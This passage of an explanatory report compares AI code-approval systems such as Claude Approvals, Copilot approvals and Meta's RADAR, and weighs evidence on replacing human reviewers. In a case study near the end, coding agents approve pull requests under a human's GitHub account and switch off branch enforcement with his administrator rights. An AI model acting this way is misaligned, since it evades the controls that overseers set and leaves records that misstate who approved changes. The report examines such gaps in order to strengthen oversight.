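The two `package` files list a JavaScript project's dependencies and their exact versions. Projects in other languages use different files. The paths that start with `**/` cover agent instructions in other folders, including the help pages folder. If a developer edits `docs/CLAUDE.md`, both rules match and the stricter one applies, so a colleague has to approve the change.

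The second rule has no condition that could switch it off, and it covers dependency updates from bots too.

The company can again add `if: claude/code_review = pass` to make Claude wait for a clean review before approving changes to the help pages. Mawer opposes letting classifiers remove reviewers, but this condition would only add a check before Claude's approval, since the company has already decided that help pages don't need a colleague's review.

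A new code folder, such as `search`, wouldn't match either rule, so the company should also keep its GitHub rule requiring an approval and add new folders to the list.

This policy saves less time than the permissive one because a colleague still reads every change to the listed code. If most of the company's pull requests change code, its review queue will change little. The policy's trial can show whether other paths are safe enough to move into the first rule.

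### Who controls the policy

An organisation Owner, the highest administrator of its Claude account, must first turn on Claude Ship. Anthropic says that once the other prerequisites are in place, anyone who can merge a policy file into a repository's default branch can turn on Claude Approvals there. A policy without a `mode` line is in enforce mode, so merging one short file may be enough for Claude to start approving changes.

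An Owner can turn Claude Approvals off for the whole organisation, and the feature stays off even if someone later merges a policy file, so an organisation that hasn't decided whether it wants AI approvals can turn them off in advance. ryanvale advises teams to have an Owner follow the official procedure and not to assume that deleting the policy file will have the same effect.

KBY News Desk recommends treating the policy as a security-sensitive file and making sure that developers can't loosen it in the same pull request that it then approves. Claude Approvals prevents this by reading the version on the default branch. A developer could still do it in two steps, though:

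1. The developer opens a pull request that lets Claude approve billing changes. The policy requires a person for this edit, but if that person can be the author, the policy doesn't demand a colleague.
2. After it merges, the developer opens a pull request that changes billing code, and Claude approves it under the new rule.

The tiered policy closes this gap by including `.claude/**` in its second rule, so a developer needs a colleague's approval even to delete that rule.

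This protection works only if the policy is in enforce mode and its check is required on GitHub. It also can't cover the pull request that adds the first policy, because there is no earlier version to apply. CODEOWNERS can help in both cases, provided that a branch rule requires approval from code owners. The imaginary company could add these lines at the end of the file, where no later line can override them:

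```text
/.claude/    @example/platform
/.github/    @example/platform
/.mcp.json   @example/platform
/REVIEW.md   @example/platform
CLAUDE.md    @example/platform
AGENTS.md    @example/platform
CODEOWNERS   @example/platform
```

Someone from the company's platform team then has to approve any change to these files. The names without a slash match files in every folder.

Anthropic's course for software teams goes further and recommends giving every path a human code owner, because GitHub can count a bot's approving review towards an ordinary approval requirement. It also advises teams to dismiss approvals after new commits, turn off bypasses and keep code owners' credentials away from agents. An agent that can log in as a code owner could approve a change under that person's name, and GitHub could not detect that nobody had read it.

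## How other systems decide which changes need a person

Teams could require a person's approval for only some changes long before Claude Approvals existed, and several companies now let an AI approve changes. These systems differ in who writes the rules, what information the rules can use, whether an AI's approval counts towards a merge, and which changes always go to a person.

### Rules that involve no AI judgment

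#### CODEOWNERS

Phalanx, a project that manages online services for the Rubin Observatory, relies almost entirely on a CODEOWNERS file to determine which changes need a person's approval. According to Phalanx's *GitHub CODEOWNERS*, every change needs a pull request, but by default nobody has to approve it. A group that wants control over its own service can add itself to the file as the owner.

A line in CODEOWNERS can't require approval from two people, because one owner's approval is enough. GitHub's newer rule for named teams can require two approvals. However, *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (GitHub, 2026) presents it as an addition to CODEOWNERS, which can also name individuals and request their reviews when no rule requires them.

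Because GitHub doesn't accept an AI as a code owner, the Extra CODEOWNERS project is developing a required check that accepts an app's approval if the team has delegated approval for that path and owner to the app. Its example is an app that approves routine updates to `uv.lock`, a list of exact library versions a Python project uses. Mawer would want a colleague to read such an update. The project's developers don't yet consider it ready for real use.

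#### GitLab's approval policies

GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, calls pull requests "merge requests". Customers on its Ultimate plan can write approval policies in YAML, as GitLab's *Merge request approval policies* explains. The policies are stored in a separate security project, and only an Owner can choose which security project a code project uses. A security team can therefore write rules for many projects at once, and a developer can't loosen them by editing a file in the code project.

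The rules can use information that a Claude policy can't. CI scans the proposed code for known vulnerabilities, leaked passwords and software licences, and a rule can require approval based on the results. For example, a company could require a maintainer's approval for any change that introduces a critical vulnerability that already has a fix. Rules can also depend on the target branch or on unsigned commits (those without their author's cryptographic signature), but not on a file's path or the length of the change.

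GitLab doesn't check that a scan's report is genuine, so someone who can alter the scanning job could make it report nothing. Deleting the job wouldn't avoid approval, though, because GitLab requires approval if a merge request removes a scan that the policy names.

By default, GitLab also requires approval for a change if a rule is invalid or GitLab can't evaluate it, though teams can reverse this. A team using Claude's classifiers needs to find out what happens to a change when information is missing.

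For trials, GitLab has a "warn" mode. Developers can bypass a violation if they give a reason, and GitLab records the bypass. A team could learn more from this than from Claude's observe mode, because it collects the developers' objections along with the policy's decisions. Under full enforcement, a company can still let chosen people or automated accounts bypass a policy. An AI agent with such an account would be bypassing the policy rather than approving the change.

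#### Palantir's policy file

Palantir, an American data analysis company, publishes an open-source GitHub app called policy-bot. Of these systems, it is the closest in form to Claude Approvals. A team writes its rules in a repository file called `.policy.yml`, and the app reports on each pull request whether the change satisfies them. The version of the file on the target branch applies, as with Claude's policy.

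Its rules can depend on paths, authors, the number of changed lines, labels, the target branch and the results of other checks, including CI. A team could therefore require fewer approvals once the tests pass. It can also bar the author and anyone else who contributed commits from approving.

policy-bot combines rules differently, too. Claude Approvals takes the strictest verdict, whereas a policy-bot file joins rules with "and" and "or". The imaginary company could write that a pull request needs two approvals or must change only help pages. The second rule would require no approvals at all, so a correction to a help page would pass immediately. An ordinary rule in Claude's policy can't make such an exception. The cost of policy-bot's flexibility is that someone who adds an "or" can weaken a requirement that another group wrote.

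None of this uses a model. policy-bot can pass a change that nobody has read, but it doesn't add an approving review on GitHub. If a branch rule also requires one approval, a person still has to approve the change.

### Is Claude's policy "a smarter CODEOWNERS file"?

Anthropic's comparison is fair as far as form goes, because both are files in the repository that match paths to requirements. Claude's can also distinguish a long change from a short one, count people and exclude authors, but policy-bot can do the same without AI. Anthropic adds the ability to use a model's answers, either from Code Review or from a question the team has written, and to let an AI give the approval itself.

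Comparing a Claude policy to CODEOWNERS is misleading because the two files affect a team's protection differently. With its branch rule on, CODEOWNERS can only add a requirement, and deleting every line would leave GitHub's other rules unchanged. A Claude policy can also lead to an approval that satisfies one of those other rules, so adding the file can reduce the number of people who see a change. A team that replaced CODEOWNERS with a Claude policy because it seemed smarter could lose a guarantee.

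Under Claude's policy, GitHub also still handles required checks, stale approvals and the merge. Code ownership also remains separate from approval. Even if no change to the billing code needed an owner's approval, a new employee could still use CODEOWNERS to find out whom to ask about it.

### GitHub Copilot's approvals

GitHub introduced a simpler form of AI approval on 1 September 2026, almost three months before Anthropic launched Claude Ship. Every review by Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. This assessment doesn't count towards the approvals a repository requires, but an administrator can allow Copilot to also submit an approval that does.

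Copilot's ability to approve changes is off by default, and GitHub gives administrators control over it at three levels. A company's top administrators can rule it out everywhere or leave the choice to each organisation. An organisation can turn it on or off for all its repositories, select particular ones, or leave the decision to each repository's administrators. A repository's administrators can choose the file paths where Copilot may approve changes.

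Administrators decide where Copilot may approve changes, and the model decides whether to approve each one. Under a Claude policy, the file path alone can determine whether a change is approved. Copilot's approval at least comes with a review, but the same agent looks for bugs and gives the approval, whereas Anthropic separates these jobs.

Copilot's settings are less precise than a policy file. They can require a person to approve every change in a folder, but not only the long ones. But they are harder to loosen by accident, because merging a file doesn't turn anything on. Copilot's list of paths may be enough for a team that wants AI approval only for its help pages.

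### Meta's RADAR

Meta built its own system because reviewers couldn't keep up. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year and that AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. The average change became about twice as long, and a smaller share of changes got a review within 24 hours.

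RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, looks for changes that can merge without a person. ("Diff" is Meta's word for a proposed change.) Most changes have to pass three stages:

1. **Safety checks.** Fixed rules exclude certain changes, such as those to open-source code or to code that falls under American law on financial reporting. Human authors must have a suitable role and belong to a team that responds to problems with the running software. CI results must also be acceptable.
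2. **Risk score.** A machine learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a serious problem in the live product. By default, a human author's change must be among the safest 5%. For automated sources, the limit is usually the safest 20%, or 50% if the source has a good safety record.
3. **Model review.** A language model reads the code. It accepts the change only if every part belongs to a category that Meta considers safe, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk, such as a logic error, rules the change out.

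A change that fails any stage goes to a person. If a bot's change passes, it merges after a delay, during which someone can still reject it. If a human author's change passes, the author can merge it at once and have a colleague read it afterwards. A stricter set of criteria determines whether this later reading is necessary. Claude's policy has no verdict that lets a change merge first and be read later, although this could suit teams that want to share knowledge without making anyone wait.

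RADAR also uses evidence from outside the change. Many of Meta's automated changes come from runbooks, which are saved instructions that tell an AI agent how to do one type of task. A runbook's changes can be merged automatically only if its earlier changes caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and people seldom reverted or rejected them. Meta also limits how many changes a runbook can merge in a day. The facts in a Claude policy describe the pull request, not the author's record, so a team would have to update its list of trusted bots by hand.

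The three stages don't apply everywhere. When a program makes the same mechanical edit across many files without a language model, Meta approves the program once instead of having a model review each change. Parts of the company can also set their own thresholds, and one has effectively switched off the risk score for bots and relies on the model review.

#### Results

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and it could review more than 25,000 in a day. Adams and colleagues report that people reverted RADAR's changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and that the rate of production incidents was one fiftieth of the rate for other changes. Median review time, including the wait, was 35% lower than with human reviewers.

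The paper also reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time from publishing a change to closing it. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so this figure can't be right as printed. Perhaps it means that changes with human reviewers took more than three or four times as long.

The safety figures don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR or to people at random. RADAR picks the changes that are least likely to go wrong, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. This effect could be large. In the paper, Adams and colleagues describe a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, even if every change got the same review.

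The paper also calculates both rates from all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't merge. If many of those never merged at all, the rates among merged changes would be higher. According to a footnote, experts examined the incidents and seem to have concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, though the footnote's awkward wording leaves some doubt. That conclusion is more relevant to the question than the rates are, but the experts reached it knowing how each change had turned out.

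Meta later relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31%. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety didn't suffer. However, they don't give the approval rate from before Meta relaxed the threshold, and their revert and incident rates cover the whole period, so a rise in incidents afterward might not be visible.

The paper does show that a large company can merge hundreds of thousands of selected changes this way without an obvious increase in failures. Meta also has extensive automated tests, releases changes gradually and can withdraw them quickly. A small company without these safeguards has less reason to expect the same result. Meta could test whether human review still prevents any problems by sending people a random sample of the changes that RADAR would approve and comparing the results.

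### GreenLight and PyTorch

PyTorch, an open-source library for building AI models, began at Meta. In guidelines from May 2026, PyTorch (2026) announced a plan to build an open-source version of RADAR. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reported in November that the result, GreenLight, now approves pull requests from PyTorch's maintainers.

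The plan limited automatic approval to changes by maintainers who could already approve changes to the same files. A person would still have to approve outside contributors' changes, however small. According to the guidelines, the aim is to remove friction for changes that are already easy to review, not to lower the standard for merging.

PyTorch also expected authors to read every line of AI-written code that they submitted to the main repository. If they do, a change that GreenLight approves has still had one knowledgeable reader. An author's seat in a Claude policy doesn't guarantee such a reader. But software can't easily check whether authors have followed PyTorch's norm.

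Meta's figures are little help in predicting how well GreenLight will work, because RADAR excludes open-source code and all of PyTorch's code is open source. The guidelines contain no measurements, only the comment that RADAR's approvals inside Meta "are good".

### OpenAI's practice

OpenAI has described its approach in several places, but these descriptions don't form a single policy. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes automated review as one of several ways to check systems that shouldn't be assumed trustworthy. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviewed every internal pull request and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. Positive reactions show that developers found comments useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the model missed. The reviewer was also part of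 the same Codex model that wrote code, so the two might share blind spots.

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a team that has gone further, where people "may review pull requests, but aren't required to". Engineers describe a task, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes the code and opens a pull request. Codex reviews its own work, asks other agents to review it and keeps revising until none of them requests more changes. A Claude Ship policy could come close to this by giving every folder `claude: approves` and no seats, but it would still require a person for changes to files on Anthropic's built-in list.

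OpenAI also lets an AI stop a merge. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said in a podcast that every pull request goes through an AI security scan and can't merge if the scan flags a problem, as 龙 reports in *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*. Code Review's findings, by contrast, don't block anything unless the customer sets that up. Sottiaux thinks people should spend their time discussing what a change is for and whether it is worth making, ideally before anyone writes the code.

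InfoQ lists OpenAI among the companies that automate approval but keep people involved in risky changes. The team in *Harness engineering* may therefore be an exception, or different parts of the company may have different rules for which changes need a person.

### The systems side by side

The table assumes that teams have turned on the GitHub or GitLab settings that enforce each rule.

| System | Who writes the rule | What it can read | Does an AI's approval count? | What always needs a person |
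|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODEOWNERS | The team, in its repository | File paths | Not as a code owner's | Changes to files with an owner |
| GitLab's policies | Usually a security team, in a separate project | Security scans, licences, branches, commit signatures | The policy gives AI no role | Changes that violate a rule, unless someone with permission bypasses it |
| Palantir's policy-bot | The team, in its repository | Paths, authors, size, labels, branches, CI results | The app makes no AI judgment, but a rule can require no approvals | Whatever the team's rules reserve |
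| Claude Approvals | The team, in its repository | Paths, facts about the pull request, Code Review, the team's classifiers | Yes, where the policy allows it | A short built-in list of files, and whatever the team adds |
| Copilot's approvals | Administrators, in GitHub's settings | Paths, and Copilot's own review | Yes, if administrators turn it on | Files outside the allowed paths |
| RADAR | Meta, with thresholds for each part of the company | Author or source, past record, files, CI results, risk score, model review | Yes, and the change can merge without a person | Open-source and financial-reporting code, and changes that fail a stage |
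| GreenLight | PyTorch's maintainers | Risk criteria modelled on RADAR's, and the author's approval rights | Yes, for maintainers | Changes by people who can't approve those files |
| OpenAI's practice | OpenAI's engineers | Reviews by several agents, security scans | Yes, on at least one team | Nothing on that team; risky changes, according to InfoQ's broader account |

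## Whether an AI's approval can replace a second person's

The companies that let an AI approve changes use different systems but rely on much the same argument. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, makes it most fully. Applied to routine changes, it has four premises:

1. Coding agents produce more code than people can read closely.
2. People already approve many routine changes after little more than a glance.
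3. AI review finds enough of the faults.
4. A written policy can separate routine changes from risky ones.

If all four are true, a team loses little by letting an AI approve its routine changes. Monperrus, a computer scientist at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, would still have people approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable. He relied on other researchers' findings and ran no experiment himself.

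The argument's premises are all about faults in the code. A second person's approval also spreads knowledge and makes someone else accountable for the change, so the argument could be right about bugs and still leave out something a team needs.

### More code than people can read

According to Monperrus, developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code. Anthropic says its code output per engineer grew 200% in a year, which means it tripled. If a company starting from that 10–15% had the same growth and reviewed code with the same care, review would take up 30–45% of its developers' time.

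A shortage of human reviewers doesn't by itself justify going without them. A team can also limit what its agents produce or spend more time reviewing, and open-source projects seem to have done something like this. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller et al., 2026) examined merged GitHub pull requests written by coding agents. In mid-2025, more than half had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for pull requests written by people.

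For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agents' changes get more independent review than people's if this developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. A Claude policy with one seat may require no person other than this developer.

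Other studies find that many changes never had a second reader. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the submitter also merged 77.5% of agents' merged pull requests and 57.6% of people's. AI approval would therefore not displace a second person in many open-source projects, but it could at companies that require one approval for each change.

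### How closely people read before they approve

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) cites earlier studies of human code review that found a comment-free rate of 64.7% and an "LGTM" rate of 18%. LGTM stands for "looks good to me", which reviewers often write instead of a detailed comment. The paper also cites research in which about 75% of review comments concerned how easy the code would be to maintain, such as its naming and structure, rather than whether it worked. Monperrus relies on a Microsoft study that concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", at least not deep errors of logic.

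These figures fit the claim that people skim, but they don't prove it. A reviewer who carefully reads a correct three-line change has nothing to say about it. To tell that reviewer from one who never looked, researchers would have to put faults into changes and count how many reviewers notice them.

Anthropic's own figures have the same weakness. When Anthropic introduced Code Review in March 2026, it reported that 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments before it used the tool and 54% did afterwards. People may have been skimming the other 84%, or many of those changes may have needed no comment. The increase is also hard to interpret because Code Review itself posts comments. The figures don't measure how many more bugs Anthropic's engineers fixed or how many still reached users.

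Anthropic has better evidence about people's attention, but it concerns a different decision. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. It also describes an experiment in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

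This evidence applies to code review only by analogy. A permission request concerns one command and interrupts someone's work, sometimes dozens of times a day, while a pull request contains a whole change, usually with an explanation, and a colleague is waiting for an answer. The testers were also working in a test environment, not on software they cared about.

The same users were much more critical of Claude's plans for its work, rejecting 39% of them. People may therefore pay more attention to a few important decisions than to many small ones. This supports a policy that requires fewer human reviews, as long as people still review the important decisions.

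### How many faults AI reviewers find

In 2026, researchers tested AI reviewers on several kinds of fault:

- Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, started from known bugs in open-source Python projects. They traced each bug to the pull request that had introduced it and had AI agents review that pull request.
- *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a test made from issues that human reviewers had raised on real pull requests.
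- Yang and colleagues collected nearly 2,000 concerns that people had raised about agent instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md`, and checked whether three coding agents raised them too.
- Mahmud gave twelve models pairs of hardware designs, one correct and one with a bug, in a study that *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) summarises.

| Source | Faults to find | Share that AI reviewers found |
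|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | Bugs that had got into Python projects | About a third, for the best systems |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Issues that human reviewers had raised | About 40% |
| Yang and colleagues | Human reviewers' concerns about instruction files | 1.3–3.9% |
| Mahmud | Bugs in hardware designs | At least 96.5%, for all but one model |

The results depend heavily on where the faults came from. All the bugs that Pereira and colleagues used had been merged, so anyone who reviewed the original change had missed them. An AI that finds a third of these bugs is finding some that people overlooked. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, people had raised every issue, so human reviewers would score 100% by design. Neither test can show whether people or AI systems review better, but together they suggest that each finds faults the other misses.

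How many bugs an AI reviewer finds also depends on the model it uses. The best systems in the test by Pereira and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and found nearly half of the most severe bugs. OpenAI has since released newer models, and the test didn't include Anthropic's Code Review, so a current system may do considerably better. Pereira and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI agents should help human reviewers and "not gate merges".

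They also found that the usefulness of a reviewer's comments can be a poor guide to how many bugs it misses. Gemini Code Assist, a Google product, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful. Anthropic reported in its March announcement that engineers marked fewer than 1% of Code Review's findings as incorrect. This suggests that Code Review raises few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many bugs it misses.

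In the hardware test, the models missed very few bugs but rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs. A team could tolerate these false alarms if it let Claude approve a change only after a clean review, because each one would just send a harmless change to a colleague. But a single hardware design is probably much easier to check than a pull request whose effects spread through a large repository.

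#### What a colleague adds after an AI review

Code Review posts the same findings whether Claude or a person approves the change. Letting Claude approve changes doesn't uncover more bugs, and the team misses any that a colleague would have found afterwards. How much a team loses depends on the bugs that people still catch after an AI has reviewed the code.

Suppose that Code Review finds 60 of 100 bugs and a colleague who reads carefully finds 10 of the other 40. Removing the colleague raises the number of missed bugs from 30 to 40. If the colleague only glances at each change and finds just one of the 40, removing them raises the number from 39 to 40. A team can't tell from the results in the table which case is closer to its own. As with RADAR, having careful human readers check a random sample of changes would help the team find out.

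Manji (2026) hints at what those readers might add in *Who Approved This?*, a study of his own financial software company. He asked the company's two software engineers when their reviews had made a difference, and both described cases in which they had compared a change with something outside the diff. Two answers prove little, but they fit the refund example, in which only the terms of sale could reveal the mistake.

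### When the same model writes and reviews the code

If Claude writes a change, Code Review may miss a fault for the same reason that Claude introduced it. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), by a software developer, makes this objection to the Claude Code team's process, where every AI reviewer is Claude. Several agents vote on each finding, but if Claude has a blind spot, all of them may share it.

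In his own projects, paddo has a model from another company review code after Claude. Over about five weeks, 51 of these reviews covered a change that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those found a serious bug. One of the bugs counted a refund twice after a payment service failed to respond in time. But the 29 reviews covered only about ten changes, and 12 of the reviews were of a single large pull request. Some of the bugs were introduced by changes made after Claude's review. paddo also did not report what another review by Claude would have found, so part of the benefit may have come from reviewing the code twice rather than from using a different model.

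Song (2026) made that comparison in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, whereas one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from the difference between the models. Because the errors were planted, the experiment shows that two models notice different things, but not that Claude overlooks its own mistakes. The experiment was also small, and Song couldn't verify all the records of Claude's reviews.

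Claude Ship uses separate agents to write and review fixes, so the reviewer starts fresh. Song found little benefit from a fresh start alone. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, Claude reached 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session where it had written the text, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tests more directly whether models overlook their own errors. Several models converted programs from Python 2 to Python 3, a newer version of the programming language, and then reviewed the result. Some converted programs behaved differently from the originals without producing an error message. For example, dividing the whole number 7 by 2 gives 3 in Python 2 but 3.5 in Python 3. On average, the models caught about 68% of these errors in their own work, but one model caught all of its errors and another caught none. Some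 models correctly explained how division had changed and then concluded that their program still worked the same way.

A different model isn't always the better reviewer. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems, then review and correct the solutions without running them.

| Who wrote the solution | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
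|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired three of its own solutions and broke three when it reviewed them, while GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's and broke 13. A mistaken reviewer would do less direct damage in Claude Ship, because Code Review only comments. Still, the results show that the reviewer's ability matters at least as much as its independence. Self-review can also help, as it did for GPT-5.5.

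The evidence therefore supports having a second strong model review code that Claude has written. As with CI, a team that wants this review before every merge would have to make it a required check on GitHub. The team should also confirm that the check fails when the tool finds a serious bug.

### Telling routine changes from risky ones

Even a reviewer that misses many bugs may be good enough for changes that can do little harm, so much depends on whether a policy can identify those changes. Meta's RADAR shows that a company can sort hundreds of thousands of changes by risk, although its results also depend on tests and a risk model that most teams don't have. Mawer's measurement suggests that a policy can also sort changes badly, because the permissive starter policy would have treated almost every change to agent instructions, dependencies and CI workflows as routine.

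Anthropic's March announcement describes a one-line change to a running service that looked like the kind people approve quickly. Code Review found that the change would have stopped the service from checking who its users were. The engineer who wrote it said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the problem. Anthropic uses the story to show the value of AI review, but it also shows that a size limit alone can let a dangerous change through.

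Agent instruction files can have a large effect, but both people and AI review them weakly. No compiler or test can check whether a sentence in `AGENTS.md` is true. One such file contained an instruction to use a version of the Go programming language that didn't exist yet. Yang and colleagues examined 2,870 pull requests that changed these files and found that 71.9% received no substantive review of the instructions. In 69% of cases, the pull request also changed other files, which would have divided the reviewer's attention.

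The agents scored very low on these files, but Yang and colleagues gave them no credit for valid concerns that the human reviewers hadn't raised, and the agents included Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 but not Anthropic's Code Review. Even so, the agents had the whole repository to work with and missed nearly everything that people had noticed, such as false statements and unnecessary rules. This is a strong reason to require a second person for these files, as the tiered policy does.

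The fourth premise therefore holds well for files whose names or locations reveal the risk, but for ordinary code it depends on how far the team can trust its classifiers.

### The Claude Code team's process and results

Anthropic's main evidence that the whole arrangement can work comes from its own Claude Code team, where Claude writes about 90% of the code. Wang reports that from June to September 2026, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team later reverted fell by more than 40%.

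Each change goes through several stages:

1. Before opening a pull request, Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent then reviews the diff without seeing the first agent's conversation.
2. On the pull request, CI, Claude's code review and a separate security review can each block the merge.
3. The team's risk classifier sets the number of human approvals. According to paddo, changes to billing, CI files and the program's automatic updater always need a person.
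4. A merge queue runs the checks again with the change added to the latest version of the default branch.
5. Anthropic's employees use the new version first, with the change behind a switch that can turn it off. The team then releases it gradually, and the author and an engineer on duty watch for problems.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with no more than one person involved, and that person can be the author. It tracks how many people approve each change and how long the change waits for them. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because time saved on review is worth little if people spend it repairing the product.

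According to paddo, the team also tests its reviewer by turning each past incident into a test case. It drops any change to the reviewer's model, tools or instructions that doesn't raise the reviewer's score. After one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review in a night, the team limited reviews to three rounds, after which the reviewer asks the author to rethink the change.

#### What the figures cannot show

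The lower revert rate is encouraging, since a lot of badly reviewed code should have pushed it up. But the figures can't show that AI approval caused the improvement, or even that it did no harm. Better tests, a new model or smaller pull requests could also have lowered the rate, and Anthropic's launch post for Claude Ship calls Claude's review "one layer of a broader process". There was no comparison group, such as a similar team that kept a human approver for every change over the same months.

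The share of reverted changes can also fall while their number rises, and users notice the number of failures more than the share. A team that merges 1,000 pull requests and reverts 5% has 50 reverts. If it then merges 2,000 and reverts 3%, it has 60.

Reverts are also an incomplete measure of failure. The Claude Code team can switch off a faulty feature or fix it with a new change, and neither counts as a revert. A security hole may go unnoticed for months, but the team published its figures on 15 October, only weeks after the last changes merged. The figures also combine changes that a person approved with changes that no person approved. Separate revert rates would be more informative, but they would still favour the changes without human approval, because the classifier sends the riskier ones to people.

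As with RADAR, adopting the idea doesn't give a team the safeguards around it. A Claude Ship customer that lacks good tests, gradual release and fast rollback would be removing people from the process without much of what makes their absence tolerable.

### What a second reader learns

An AI's approval doesn't help the team understand its code, which is the other purpose of code review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in their head. The same is true of many large programs that people wrote by hand, but somebody usually understood each part of those programs when it was new.

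Atomic Object's *Here’s What I’m Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* gives the view of a developer whose team now treats an AI tool's approval as enough to merge. The developer had enjoyed reviewing colleagues' pull requests as a way to learn about unfamiliar parts of the system and discuss technical preferences, and is somewhat sad about the change.

Monperrus thinks agents can share knowledge more reliably by writing explanations and updating the documentation with every merge. He accepts that teams may lose informal conversations and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace them. But explanations help only if someone reads them, and a busy developer has less reason to read about a change that no longer needs their approval. Teams that delegate approval would do well to set aside time for reading, for example by having a colleague read a few merged changes each week.

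### Who answers for an approved change

A second person's approval also divides responsibility. Auditors call this separation of duties, meaning that nobody should be able to write a change and put it into the product alone. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* says that requiring another developer's approval built accountability into modern software.

Manji's company shows how approval records can suggest a separation of duties that didn't exist. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a business protects customer data, and required someone other than the author to approve every change to its default branch. Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions at once, and they used his GitHub account. From 3 October to 16 October 2026, people and agents merged 263 pull requests under this rule, excluding those from a dependency bot. For 71 of them (27%), the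 only valid approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account.

GitHub recorded all 71 as ordinary approvals by Manji. He had made some of the decisions himself and had an agent pass them on, and he had left others to the agent. He kept no record of which were which. Before the rule was fully in force, agents had also switched off GitHub's enforcement for individual merges. They could do this because his account had administrator rights.

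Claude Approvals avoids part of this problem by approving under its own name, although its approval still doesn't supply a second person. Someone who looks at the pull request later can see that an AI approved it and read the reasons in its comment. This is a more accurate record than the name of a person who never read the change.

An auditor may or may not require a second person's approval, depending on the standard and on what the company has promised. According to Manji, the relevant part of SOC 2 requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way but doesn't prescribe review by two people. His company chose to show that it does this by having someone other than the author approve each change. Another company could describe its approval policy and Claude's part in it, and the auditor would judge whether that is enough.

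If a standard, a contract or the company's own rules require the author and approver to be different people, Claude's approval can't meet that requirement. GitHub may still count Claude's approval and allow the merge, so a passed branch rule wouldn't prove that a second person approved the change. The company needs an enforced seat that excludes authors, or a GitHub rule that requires approval from a named team. It also has to prevent agents from using its employees' accounts, as Manji's case shows.

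Developers also want to know who is responsible. In the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 59.5% of respondents asked for safeguards such as a person's explanation of an AI-written change, disclosure of how the author had used AI, or a clear human owner. The Claude Code team makes the author responsible, with the motto "You land it, you own it" ("land" means merge). That works if the author has read the change and can fix it. It doesn't protect against a malicious author, who would only have to get the change past a model.

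Some responsibility also moves to the people who wrote and approved the policy. When a team merges a rule that lets Claude approve pull requests, it makes a decision about every future change the rule covers, most of which nobody has written yet, whereas a colleague who approves a pull request decides on only one change. The repository's history shows who made the team's decision if the team required a second person to approve the rule itself.
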